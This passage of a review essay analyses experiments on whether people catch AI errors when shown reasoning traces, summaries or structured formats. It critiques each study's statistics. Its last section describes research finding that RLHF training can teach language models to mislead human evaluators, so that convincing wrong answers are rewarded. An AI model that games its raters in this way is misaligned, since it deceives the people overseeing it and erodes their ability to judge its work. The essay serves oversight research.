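| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Measured by *d′*, the trace group told right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the group that saw two-sided explanations. The trace results don't fit the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference.

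The researchers also write in their introduction that traces significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest with the answer alone. They suggest in a footnote that participants who saw only the answer knew too little to tell whether it was right. That is plausible, but it implies that the other formats, including the trace, gave participants something useful.

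The conclusion fits one-sided explanations somewhat better. They raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Both also rose in Kim's experiment with factual questions.

Even when people could see the reasoning trace, they missed 54% of wrong answers, slightly more than the 50% they would have missed by tossing a coin.

### How much 100 judgments can show

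Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the miss rates are imprecise. For a rate of 54%, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. For a difference between two groups, it is about 7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 14 points either way. The trace and answer-only groups differed by 0.2 points, so the data are compatible with the trace preventing or causing up to about 14 misses per 100 wrong answers. The true uncertainty is probably larger because each person contributed four judgments.

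The evidence is stronger for the rise in right answers accepted, from 60.4% to 75.0%. The same method gives an interval of about 2 to 28 points for this rise. But to show that the trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, we have to compare this change with the change for wrong answers, and both are uncertain. The estimated improvement is 14.8 points with a standard error of nearly 10, so it could easily be due to chance. A study would need nearly 400 judgments of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the miss rate.

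In an appendix, Palod and colleagues report regressions that account for differences between people and between problems. These compare every other format with the two-sided explanation, so they don't directly test the trace against the answer alone, but they do allow a rough comparison. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, and 1.39 times as high with the answer alone. By this measure too, people were about as likely to accept a wrong answer with the trace as with the answer alone.

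Two of the twelve comparisons of people's judgments were statistically significant. People with two-sided explanations made more correct judgments than people with only the answer (60.4% against 53.1%, *p* = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.017). Neither result is secure, because the paper states no correction for making twelve comparisons, and when the appendix compares the same proportions without the regression model, the interval for each difference includes zero.

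The advantage of two-sided over one-sided explanations at least agrees with earlier work. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, arguments for both sides also made people catch more wrong answers and accept fewer right ones. Acceptance of right answers fell further in that experiment, perhaps because ChatGPT gave equally strong arguments for two opposite verdicts, while DeepSeek V3 gave possible objections to a single answer.

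### Familiar problems and helpful traces

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments at each level of familiarity, with false trust in brackets.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer at once | Might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
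| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, as we would expect if they compared R1's answer with their own. The researchers chose participants who would mostly be unable to solve the problems, so this column probably contains few judgments, and its low scores for traces and two-sided explanations may be unreliable.

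The other two columns are more informative. People who didn't know the solution did no better than chance when they saw only R1's answer, and every kind of explanation raised their score. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure, and these produced the best results among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. But among those who said they couldn't solve it, people who saw the trace made the most correct judgments and had the lowest false trust. The gap between the two formats is only about two points, so it doesn't justify preferring the trace either.

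A trace may help someone who cannot solve the problem because some traces for wrong answers look muddled even to a reader who can't follow the physics. Participants' ratings weakly support this explanation. After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said no for 49 of the 100 traces behind wrong answers and 38 of the 100 behind right ones. These counts, and those in the next table, are based on the percentages the researchers published.

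| Participant's rating of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 98 of 113 (86.7%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 31 of 87 (35.6%) |

Participants missed 54% of the wrong answers overall, but the rate varied widely with whether they called the trace helpful. When they did, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and missed 84% of the wrong ones. When they didn't, they missed 22%. Participants rated the trace after deciding about the answer, so this difference has two possible explanations. Traces that felt clear may have made people less critical, or some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

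The ratings are also a poor guide to how a model works. Participants found 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model wrote them afterwards. They found only 56.5% of the traces helpful in this way, though these were the only text in the experiment that R1 produced while working out its answer.

### When people know something the AI does not

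A reader who can't solve a problem has little basis for rejecting a persuasive argument. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) examined the opposite situation, in which people have useful information that the AI lacks. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. Each job candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and "personality fit". The researchers generated the correct decisions with a formula that used all three scores and gave personality fit the most weight.

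Participants learned from ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, neither they nor the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could see the personality scores. For the other 20, participants could see the scores, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. The researchers had set the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second.

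For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. This order avoids one weakness of the Bansal experiment, in which people reviewing texts saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, whether initial or final. One group saw only the recommendation, after a short wait with the message "AI is thinking". The other groups also watched the AI's reasoning appear word by word, either as one paragraph or as a longer version.

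| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, personality hidden | Agreement with the AI, personality visible | Gain in accuracy from seeing personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants sensibly agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did, but their agreement fell less if they had seen its reasoning. The effect is only about four percentage points, but it is far easier to detect than any effect in the Palod experiment because each group made around 5,000 final decisions in each half. The longer version of the reasoning raised agreement no more than the brief one.

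The smaller gains in the last column may partly reflect the AI's reasoning crowding out what people knew, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but they may also reflect a higher starting point. Each gain is second-half accuracy minus first-half accuracy, and the researchers note that showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. A group that starts higher has less to gain, even if it uses its new information just as well. The agreement figures are better evidence of over-reliance, though they combine right and wrong recommendations and so don't give a miss rate.

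The experiment also showed people a model's rewrite of Gemini's reasoning, because the raw text was too long for them to read. The researchers expected reasoning to help partly because it naturally includes self-checks and signs of uncertainty. But the instructions for the extensive version called for three reasons supporting the final decision, written in the first person as if the writer were working things out in the moment. The instructions for the brief version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide".

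This removed a warning that could have helped readers. Two of the ten past candidates had the same scores, 3 for education and 2 for experience, but only one got the job, so anyone reasoning honestly from those scores would have to be unsure about similar candidates. The rewritten texts resemble the one-sided explanations in the Palod experiment more than its traces, and in both experiments one-sided text made people more inclined to go along with the AI.

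### Full traces and summaries on LSAT questions

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested real reasoning traces on more people. Its 559 participants, all in the United States, answered ten LSAT-style questions with a chatbot open beside them. They had to consult it at least once per question and could then ask it anything else. The researchers chose the questions so that the models they used got five of the ten right, and didn't tell participants when the AI was wrong.

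One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw each answer together with a short summary of the chatbot's reasoning. The last group saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
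| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw full traces did worst but thought they had done as well as everyone else. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more than the answer-only group did.

We can use these scores to estimate the minimum share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected. Even if participants got all five of the questions that the AI answered correctly, their remaining points must have come from questions it got wrong. So people who saw only the answer solved at least 24% of those questions on average, and people who saw full traces solved at least 9%. The true shares could be higher, because participants may also have rejected some of the AI's right answers. Fernandes and colleagues don't report how often people accepted right and wrong answers separately, so we can't tell whether full traces led people to accept more wrong answers, reject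 more right ones, or both.

A more serious problem is that the comparison used two different models. OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5's full traces, so the researchers used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group and GPT-5 for the other two. They matched the models' scores on the ten questions, but acknowledge that the models could still differ in style and in the kinds of mistakes they make. The lower score might come from the length of the traces, the way gpt-oss-20b writes, or something else about its answers.

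The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by giving people a chance to think before seeing the answer. It could also have hurt if some participants moved on without pressing it and missed a right answer, although participants' comments rarely mention the button.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone avoids these problems because both groups used GPT-5. Their scores differed by 0.07 of a question, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 either way. With nearly 190 people in each group, this is good evidence that the summaries made little difference to the total score. Average trust was 0.22 points higher with summaries. Summaries didn't help people recognise their own mistakes either. In both groups, confidence was only about six points higher on a 100-point scale when participants were right than when they were wrong.

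Participants' descriptions of what they did suggest why more reasoning didn't lead to more checking. In the full-trace group, 35.3% used the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, and another 31.1% let the trace guide them through the problem. Only 20.8% described working out an answer and comparing it with the AI's, versus 28.6% in the summary group. Another 10.4% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and some asked the chatbot for a shorter version. Unlike Palod and Chen, Fernandes gave people no financial reason to get the questions right. The £0.40 bonus was for estimating their own score correctly.

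### Reading a trace as a record of how the AI worked

Palod and colleagues suspect that traces persuade people because they read like a human expert working through a problem, which leads readers to conclude that the model reasoned its way to the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether readers can tell how a model uses the sentences in its own trace (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025).

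In one study, researchers took reasoning traces that two open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3, had produced for easy school arithmetic problems. To test whether a later sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions about which of four earlier sentences a marked sentence depended on.

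In one example, a man named James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The marked sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct earlier sentence to choose was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model went on to something else. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that restates the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres.

Participants got 29.0% of the questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. They scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Spending longer on a question didn't help.

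People may still be able to find mistakes in a trace. Anyone can confirm from the problem that the sentence about James's sprints is true, whatever made the model write it at that point. Levy and colleagues measured what influenced the model's next sentence, which can differ from what logically supports it. Their result, like the dispute over faithfulness, therefore matters mainly for readers who trust a trace without checking its statements.

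### Where the results conflict

Palod, Chen and Fernandes each found that seeing the AI's reasoning made people accept more right answers, agree with the AI more often or say they trusted it more. None of their experiments clearly showed that a trace or a summary helped people reject wrong answers.

The results for full traces conflict. In the Palod experiment, people with the trace judged 60.5% of answers correctly, compared with 53.1% for people with only the answer. In the Fernandes experiment, people with full traces scored lower. This may be because the experiments used different models, or because their participants differed in how well they did without help. Palod's participants were close to guessing when they saw only an answer, so even a weak clue could improve their judgment. Fernandes's participants did better than the AI when they saw only an answer, so following the AI could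 lower their scores. Chen's result fits this pattern too, since reasoning helped slightly when people and the AI had equal knowledge and hurt when people had more.

To settle whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people catch its mistakes, an experiment would need to show the same answers from the same model with and without the unedited reasoning trace. It would also need to collect several hundred judgments of wrong answers in each group, and report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Chen had enough judgments but edited the reasoning and reported overall agreement. Fernandes changed both the model and the format. Palod kept the answers comparable and reported results for right and wrong answers separately, but had too few participants.

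Outside these experiments, people can also check an answer with a calculator, a textbook or a second AI. The researchers in Palod's study assumed that participants used none of these, but acknowledge that they couldn't fully control what participants knew or used. A full trace might be more useful to someone who has these tools, because it gives intermediate results to test.

None of the three experiments asked participants to point to a mistake, so a rejected answer doesn't show that anyone found the error. The same is true of the experiments on AI advice. To score whether participants located the error in the Palod experiment, the researchers would have had to find the first mistake in each of R1's wrong solutions, which is slow for problems this hard.

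## Experiments that plant a known error in the steps

Experiments with planted errors can test whether people find the mistake itself, which the experiments described so far could not. Researchers take a correct solution, change one step to make it wrong, and record which step they changed. They then compare this record with where participants say the error is.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their experiment with a problem about a bathroom floor. It has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and the question is how many square feet it covers. A sound solution could go like this:

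1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. In feet, the width is 60 ÷ 12 = 5.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. In feet, the length is 120 ÷ 12 = 10.
5. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

One of the study's nine error types is a faulty unit conversion. To plant one here, a researcher could change step 2 to "60 ÷ 10 = 6" and carry the 6 through the remaining steps, for a final answer of 60 square feet. A reader who points to step 2 has probably found the error, because a random guess among the five steps would be right only one time in five.

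An edit meant to plant one error can leave two in the text, or none. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find a sentence that the conclusion depended on, then deleted it or reversed its meaning, or added an invented detail to the text. They then had the model check each edited text for the intended error and any others. Two human reviewers found the intended error in 95.8% of cases and an accidental second one in 3.3%.

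Locating natural errors takes far more work than planting them. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), ten people labelled the errors in just 13 reasoning traces, which contained 1,171 sentences with something to check. They had to discuss the cases they disagreed on and decide whether to count mistakes that the model later corrected, which they did. Researchers who plant errors avoid most of these decisions, but when the error is a missing step, the reader still has no line to point to.

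### Grade-school solutions in four layouts

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether people find errors more easily when the steps don't arrive as a block of text. They had a pool of 450 faulty and 50 sound solutions, each four to seven steps long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, converted every solution into four formats:

- *Plain text*: the steps in ordinary sentences below the problem.
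- *Interactive text*: the same steps, which the reader brings up one at a time with buttons.
- *Interactive code*: one line of simplified program code per step, with a panel that shows the current value of each quantity.
- *Interactive graph*: boxes for the quantities, with arrows for the calculations that connect them.

The three interactive formats also kept the problem visible on the left, with a short summary of its numbers, and showed each quantity in its own colour throughout.

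Each of the 125 undergraduates judged ten solutions, all in the same format. The first three columns of figures in the table come from the paper. The last column gives a range of possible miss rates, because the overall score covers nine faulty solutions and one sound one, so a group's average depends partly on how many people got the sound one right.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution | Possible miss rate |
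|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds | 18–29% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds | 10–22% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds | 8–19% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds | 5–16% |

Participants missed fewer than a third of the errors even with plain text, while people in Palod's experiment missed about half of the wrong answers regardless of format.

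Rejecting all ten solutions would have scored 90% in the first column, more than the average for any format. A format could therefore raise the score just by making people more suspicious. That should also raise false alarms, but each format had only about 31 participants, who each saw one sound solution, so there is too little data to tell whether people got better at distinguishing sound solutions from faulty ones.

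How often participants located the wrong step is better evidence. Someone who rejected every answer and picked a step at random would find the error only 14% to 25% of the time, depending on the number of steps. Participants found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% of the time with the graph. More suspicion alone is unlikely to explain that rise, so the new layouts seem to have helped people find errors.

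The instructions also told participants to look for errors, and the high base rate of mistakes made that instruction more effective. A student who has found a mistake in each of the first five solutions has good reason to keep reading the sixth until they find one, whereas a student who has read five correct solutions might stop sooner.

Participants using each of the three interactive formats judged significantly more solutions correctly than those using plain text. The evidence was strongest for the graph (*p* = 0.003), and the result for interactive text was only narrowly significant (*p* = 0.047). The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't establish that the graph is the best. It also doesn't establish that any of them saves time, although the paper's abstract reports faster responses. Times varied widely within each group, and no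 two formats differed significantly in time.

The paper also reports the same overall test result, *H*(3) = 13.12 and *p* = 0.004, for accuracy, localisation and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats do differ between measures, and they can still support the conclusions about accuracy and localisation.

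It is less clear which feature of the layouts helped. Readers did about as well with interactive code, which showed all its lines at once, as with the other two layouts, so revealing one step at a time is probably not essential. The summary of the problem's numbers may have helped, because readers can compare it directly with the numbers in the steps. In the bathroom problem, this would quickly expose a step that used 8-inch tiles. But if a model misread the problem while solving it, it might repeat the misreading in its summary, and the comparison would then reassure the reader. Experiments with planted errors don't test this, because the researchers start from a correct reading of the problem and then alter a step.

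### Six ways of organising GPT-5's reasoning

Zhou's participants rated plain text lowest for most purposes, so their preferences roughly matched their results. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reported more worrying results. It compared six formats based on different ways of prompting a model to reason, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote solutions in all six.

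The simplest format gave a direct answer with little reasoning. Another worked through the problem step by step. A third showed several independent attempts and the answer that most of them agreed on. The remaining three were more structured. One made a plan and then carried it out, one worked through a series of smaller questions, and one filled in a general template for the problem.

The problems included school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions that require combining information from several texts. The researchers kept 27 of 140 candidate problems, all of which GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format. They planted either a wrong calculation or a false premise in the solutions to nine of these. Fifty people recruited in university classes each did three tasks on three different problems, and only one of the tasks was finding errors.

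| Format | Faulty solutions flagged | Faulty step found | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
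| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The counts for "several attempts" are larger because participants judged each attempt separately. Five people saw no difference in helpfulness between the formats.

Across all formats, participants flagged 163 of 173 faulty solutions and wrongly flagged 32 of 227 sound ones. This gives a *d′* of about 2.65, while no format in the experiments by Kim or Palod reached 0.6. Participants also leaned slightly towards rejecting solutions (*c* is about 0.25), whereas people in those earlier experiments leaned towards accepting them.

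Flagging an error was much easier than finding it. Participants picked the faulty step in 109 of the 173 faulty solutions (63%), and they chose the type of error the researchers intended in only 43 of those 109 cases. Some of the error types they could choose from overlapped, such as "incorrect assumption" and "incorrect fact, rule, or formula", but people may also sometimes have sensed which step was wrong without working out why.

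The design probably made errors unusually easy to flag. For the error-finding task, each participant read six versions of the same problem in random order, about half of them faulty. Anyone who had already read a sound version knew the right answer and could notice when a later version departed from it. The scoring also raised the number of catches, because Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error. Those responses account for ten of the 163 catches. The same response counted as a false alarm when the solution was sound.

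### How much the differences between formats show

The paper reports localisation as 95.5% (21 of 22) for the step-by-step format and 52.2% (12 of 23) for the template. These figures leave out participants who missed the error or couldn't decide, so they measure how often people who named a step chose the right one. The table above counts every faulty solution, which lowers the figures to 87.5% and 44.4%.

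Either way, the gap between these two formats is too large to be due to chance alone. But the samples are small, so each figure is very uncertain. A 95% interval is about 78% to 99% for 21 out of 22, and about 33% to 71% for 12 out of 23. The comparison also isn't entirely fair. The researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, the template and the smaller questions, so participants using those formats faced a different mix of problems.

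The false alarm rates are weaker evidence because they come from few judgments. They range from 7.7% for step-by-step solutions (two of 26 judgments) to 20.8% for smaller questions (five of 24), and the paper describes the second as about 2.7 times the first. If the two formats were equivalent, a difference this large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that people make the most false alarms with the format they consider best for catching mistakes. Participants did choose smaller questions most often as the format that made errors easiest to locate (13 votes) and that encouraged them to evaluate the solution critically (16 votes). They also found the faulty step more often with this format than with any other except step-by-step solutions, so their confidence in it for locating errors was reasonable.

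The evidence of a mismatch is stronger for the plan format. It received the most votes as the most helpful overall, but participants found the faulty step in only half of its faulty solutions, compared with 21 of 24 for the step-by-step format. A plan shows readers where a solution is heading, which may make the solution feel easier to follow. It may also make an error harder to place, because a wrong idea can appear first in the plan and again in the steps that follow. The preference was slight, though, at 13 votes to 11. Participants also gave the step-by-step format the highest average ratings for ease of understanding and willingness to rely on it, so they did appreciate the format that worked best for them.

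### Flawed arguments for moral verdicts

Park and colleagues deliberately chose a subject in which readers have no independent way to check a conclusion, as they do in arithmetic. They showed people a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest lacked an important step, contradicted itself or contained an invented detail.

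Each of the 800 participants saw one case and answered three questions in a fixed order: whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. They answered the last two on a scale from 1 to 7. They didn't have to say where the error was, so the experiment measures whether people can detect an error but not whether they can locate it.

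Participants reported an error in 15.5% of the sound arguments. They caught 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the missing steps, understandably, since an omission leaves no text to object to. Averaged over the three types, they missed about 42%, a much higher rate than in Zhou's or Lim's experiment, even though the researchers again asked directly about errors. Each participant saw only one case, so they had no chance to learn that errors were common.

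The more participants agreed with the verdict, the more they trusted the system, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who reported an error tended to trust the system less and agree with the verdict less, but these correlations were weaker (−0.45 for trust and −0.29 for agreement).

A correlation among three answers from the same person can't show which answer influenced the others. Someone who likes a verdict may read the argument less critically, but someone who finds a flaw may also turn against the verdict. Park and colleagues likewise say that their results don't show that agreement reduces attention. But they also varied the verdict itself. Half of the cases presented the verdict that matched the label in an existing collection of moral scenarios, and half presented the opposite one.

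| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matches label | Trust, verdict matches label | Reported an error, opposite verdict | Trust, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

People trusted the system more when it reached the expected verdict using an invented detail (3.02) than when it reached the opposite verdict by sound reasoning (1.97). Trust also fell, from 4.45 to 3.02, when the verdict stayed the same but the reasoning got worse. But changing the verdict affected trust more than any of the planted errors did.

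Basing trust on the verdict can be reasonable. The trust question was about "similar judgments", and a moral verdict that seems plainly wrong is good evidence that the system would judge other cases badly. People usually have firmer views about whether an act is acceptable than about whether an argument has left out a premise, so when they haven't noticed a flaw in the argument, the verdict may be the best evidence they have. But relying on the verdict is risky when it looks right and the reasoning is bad, because it gives people no reason to suspect a problem. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the flaw reported average trust of 3.12, almost the same as for sound reasoning (3.23), while those who caught it averaged 1.99.

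Disagreeing with the verdict made people readier to report an error, but no better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones. They caught many more of the planted errors when they disagreed, but they also reported far more errors in sound reasoning. For the three types of error combined, *d′* is about 1.6 with the expected verdict and 1.1 with the opposite one, while *c* moves from −0.9 to about zero. Each figure in the table comes from roughly 100 people, so the apparent fall in *d′* may be due to chance.

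Some of these false alarms are also debatable, which is seldom the case in arithmetic. A participant who thinks a verdict is morally wrong may reasonably conclude that the argument for it must contain a mistake, even if its steps follow from one another.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how sure the reasoning sounded. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and the confident version used "definitely" and "it is evident that", among other phrases. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Average trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively.

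The paper calls these percentages detection rates, but they appear to include the sound arguments. Participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed arguments on average and in about 48% of all arguments, and only the 48% figure is close to the average across the three tones. If so, part of the drop with confident wording could be due to fewer false alarms, which would be welcome. False alarms can't account for the whole drop, since the paper reports that it was largest for missing steps. Confident wording seems to make people generally less inclined to report errors, much as agreeing with the verdict does.

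A summary could accidentally make the same change. In one natural error from the study by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, the model first recalled baseball statistics and marked them as uncertain, in words such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figures as established fact, without new evidence. Someone who read only the later steps, or a summary based on them, would have missed the warning.

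### Finding errors that nobody planted

That study looked at full reasoning traces, which are longer and messier than solutions with a planted error. The researchers first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, aged 21 to 31, most of whom worked in or studied computing. Eight of the nine said they looked at traces sometimes or often. The researchers then gave them a trace that contained errors and asked them to understand it, identify the faulty steps and work out what had caused them.

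The nine users checked the trace in different ways. One first considered whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for places where the model repeated itself, taking repetition as a sign of difficulty. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't follow conclusions back to their premises because the model kept branching off and revising earlier steps. To check a claim, users searched the web or relied on what they already knew. The survey doesn't report how many of the errors they found, so we can't tell how much these difficulties mattered.

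The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspicious steps in red and draws lines from each step to the later ones that depend on it. They asked 16 users to try it on two faulty traces. One was a 97-step solution to a calculation problem, in which the model wrote that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column but then did not reduce the thousands digit. A mathematics student found the error by starting at the final answer and following the red lines back to the step where it began.

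Users rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether the solution was correct. The study had no comparison group using plain text and reported no detection rates, so the ratings are evidence that people liked the tool, but not that they caught more errors with it. Lim's results are a reason not to infer one from the other.

The tool also gave users a different task from the one in the planted-error experiments. On the 13 labelled traces, it flagged an average of 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Users therefore have to dismiss roughly two false flags for every correct one. The interviews can't show whether people do this well, start to believe the flags, or start to ignore them. One user said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning" after the tool had pointed to it.

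### Why people catch so many planted errors

Participants in the arithmetic and puzzle experiments had several advantages in catching errors. They could mostly solve the problems themselves, the solutions were short, and the researchers had told them that there might be errors. Errors were also common, appearing in 90% of solutions in Zhou's experiment and more than 40% in Lim's. The designs differ in too many ways to separate the effects of these advantages, but most of the advantages would be smaller for someone using a chatbot to finish homework or a report.

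The effect of common errors is the easiest to quantify. Suppose people were as accurate as Lim's participants, who caught 94% of faulty solutions and wrongly objected to 14% of sound ones, but only 5% of solutions were faulty. Out of 1,000 solutions, they would catch 47 of the 50 errors. They would also object to about 134 of the 950 sound solutions, so nearly three quarters of their objections would be mistaken. Each mistaken objection would take time, and a sensible person would probably start to object less often. They would then miss some errors that they would have caught in the experiment.

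When errors are that rare, the minute or so Zhou's participants spent on each solution may no longer be worthwhile either, if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about how people weigh the effort of checking.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones models make, because they can contradict the rest of the text. In the bathroom problem, the solution divides inches by 10 for the width but by 12 for the length, and a reader can spot the mismatch without knowing how many inches make a foot. A model with the wrong conversion factor would have divided by 10 both times. The type of error also matters. When Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six models had produced for similar moral scenarios, missing steps were the most common flaw and also the one their participants caught least often.

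Better experiments could answer most of these objections, which concern how researchers have used planted errors. A researcher could hide a few faulty solutions among many sound ones and give participants another reason to read them, such as learning a method they will need for a later problem. At the end, participants could mention anything odd they had noticed, and the researcher could score their answers against the known location of each error. None of the four studies tried this, and the three that measured detection asked every participant outright whether there was an error.

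## Experiments that compare wrong answers from different models

Researchers who plant errors choose what the mistakes look like, but a model's own mistakes can change with each new version. Several studies have therefore kept the checking task the same and varied who or what wrote the answers. If people miss more of one model's errors than another's, something about that model's answers may make the errors harder to see.

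### Training a model to please its raters

Developers often refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's responses or choose the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher predicted ratings. This works as long as people rate good answers highly. But if raters overlook an error, a convincing wrong answer gets as high a rating as a right one, and training can unintentionally strengthen whatever made it convincing.

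Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead people during ordinary training. In most earlier experiments, researchers had told a model to deceive people or trained it in ways designed to make it misbehave.

They used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

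The researchers first trained two small open models to imitate good answers. They then trained the question-answering model further in two separate ways. One used a task-specific reward model based on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models.

Because the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, they imitated the way people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

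### The evaluators and their pay

The 35 evaluators for the question task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. The 10 evaluators for the programming task were students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired more people for both tasks but dropped the careless ones after a practice round, including those who simply agreed with the model. The researchers didn't tell evaluators which version of a model had written an answer.

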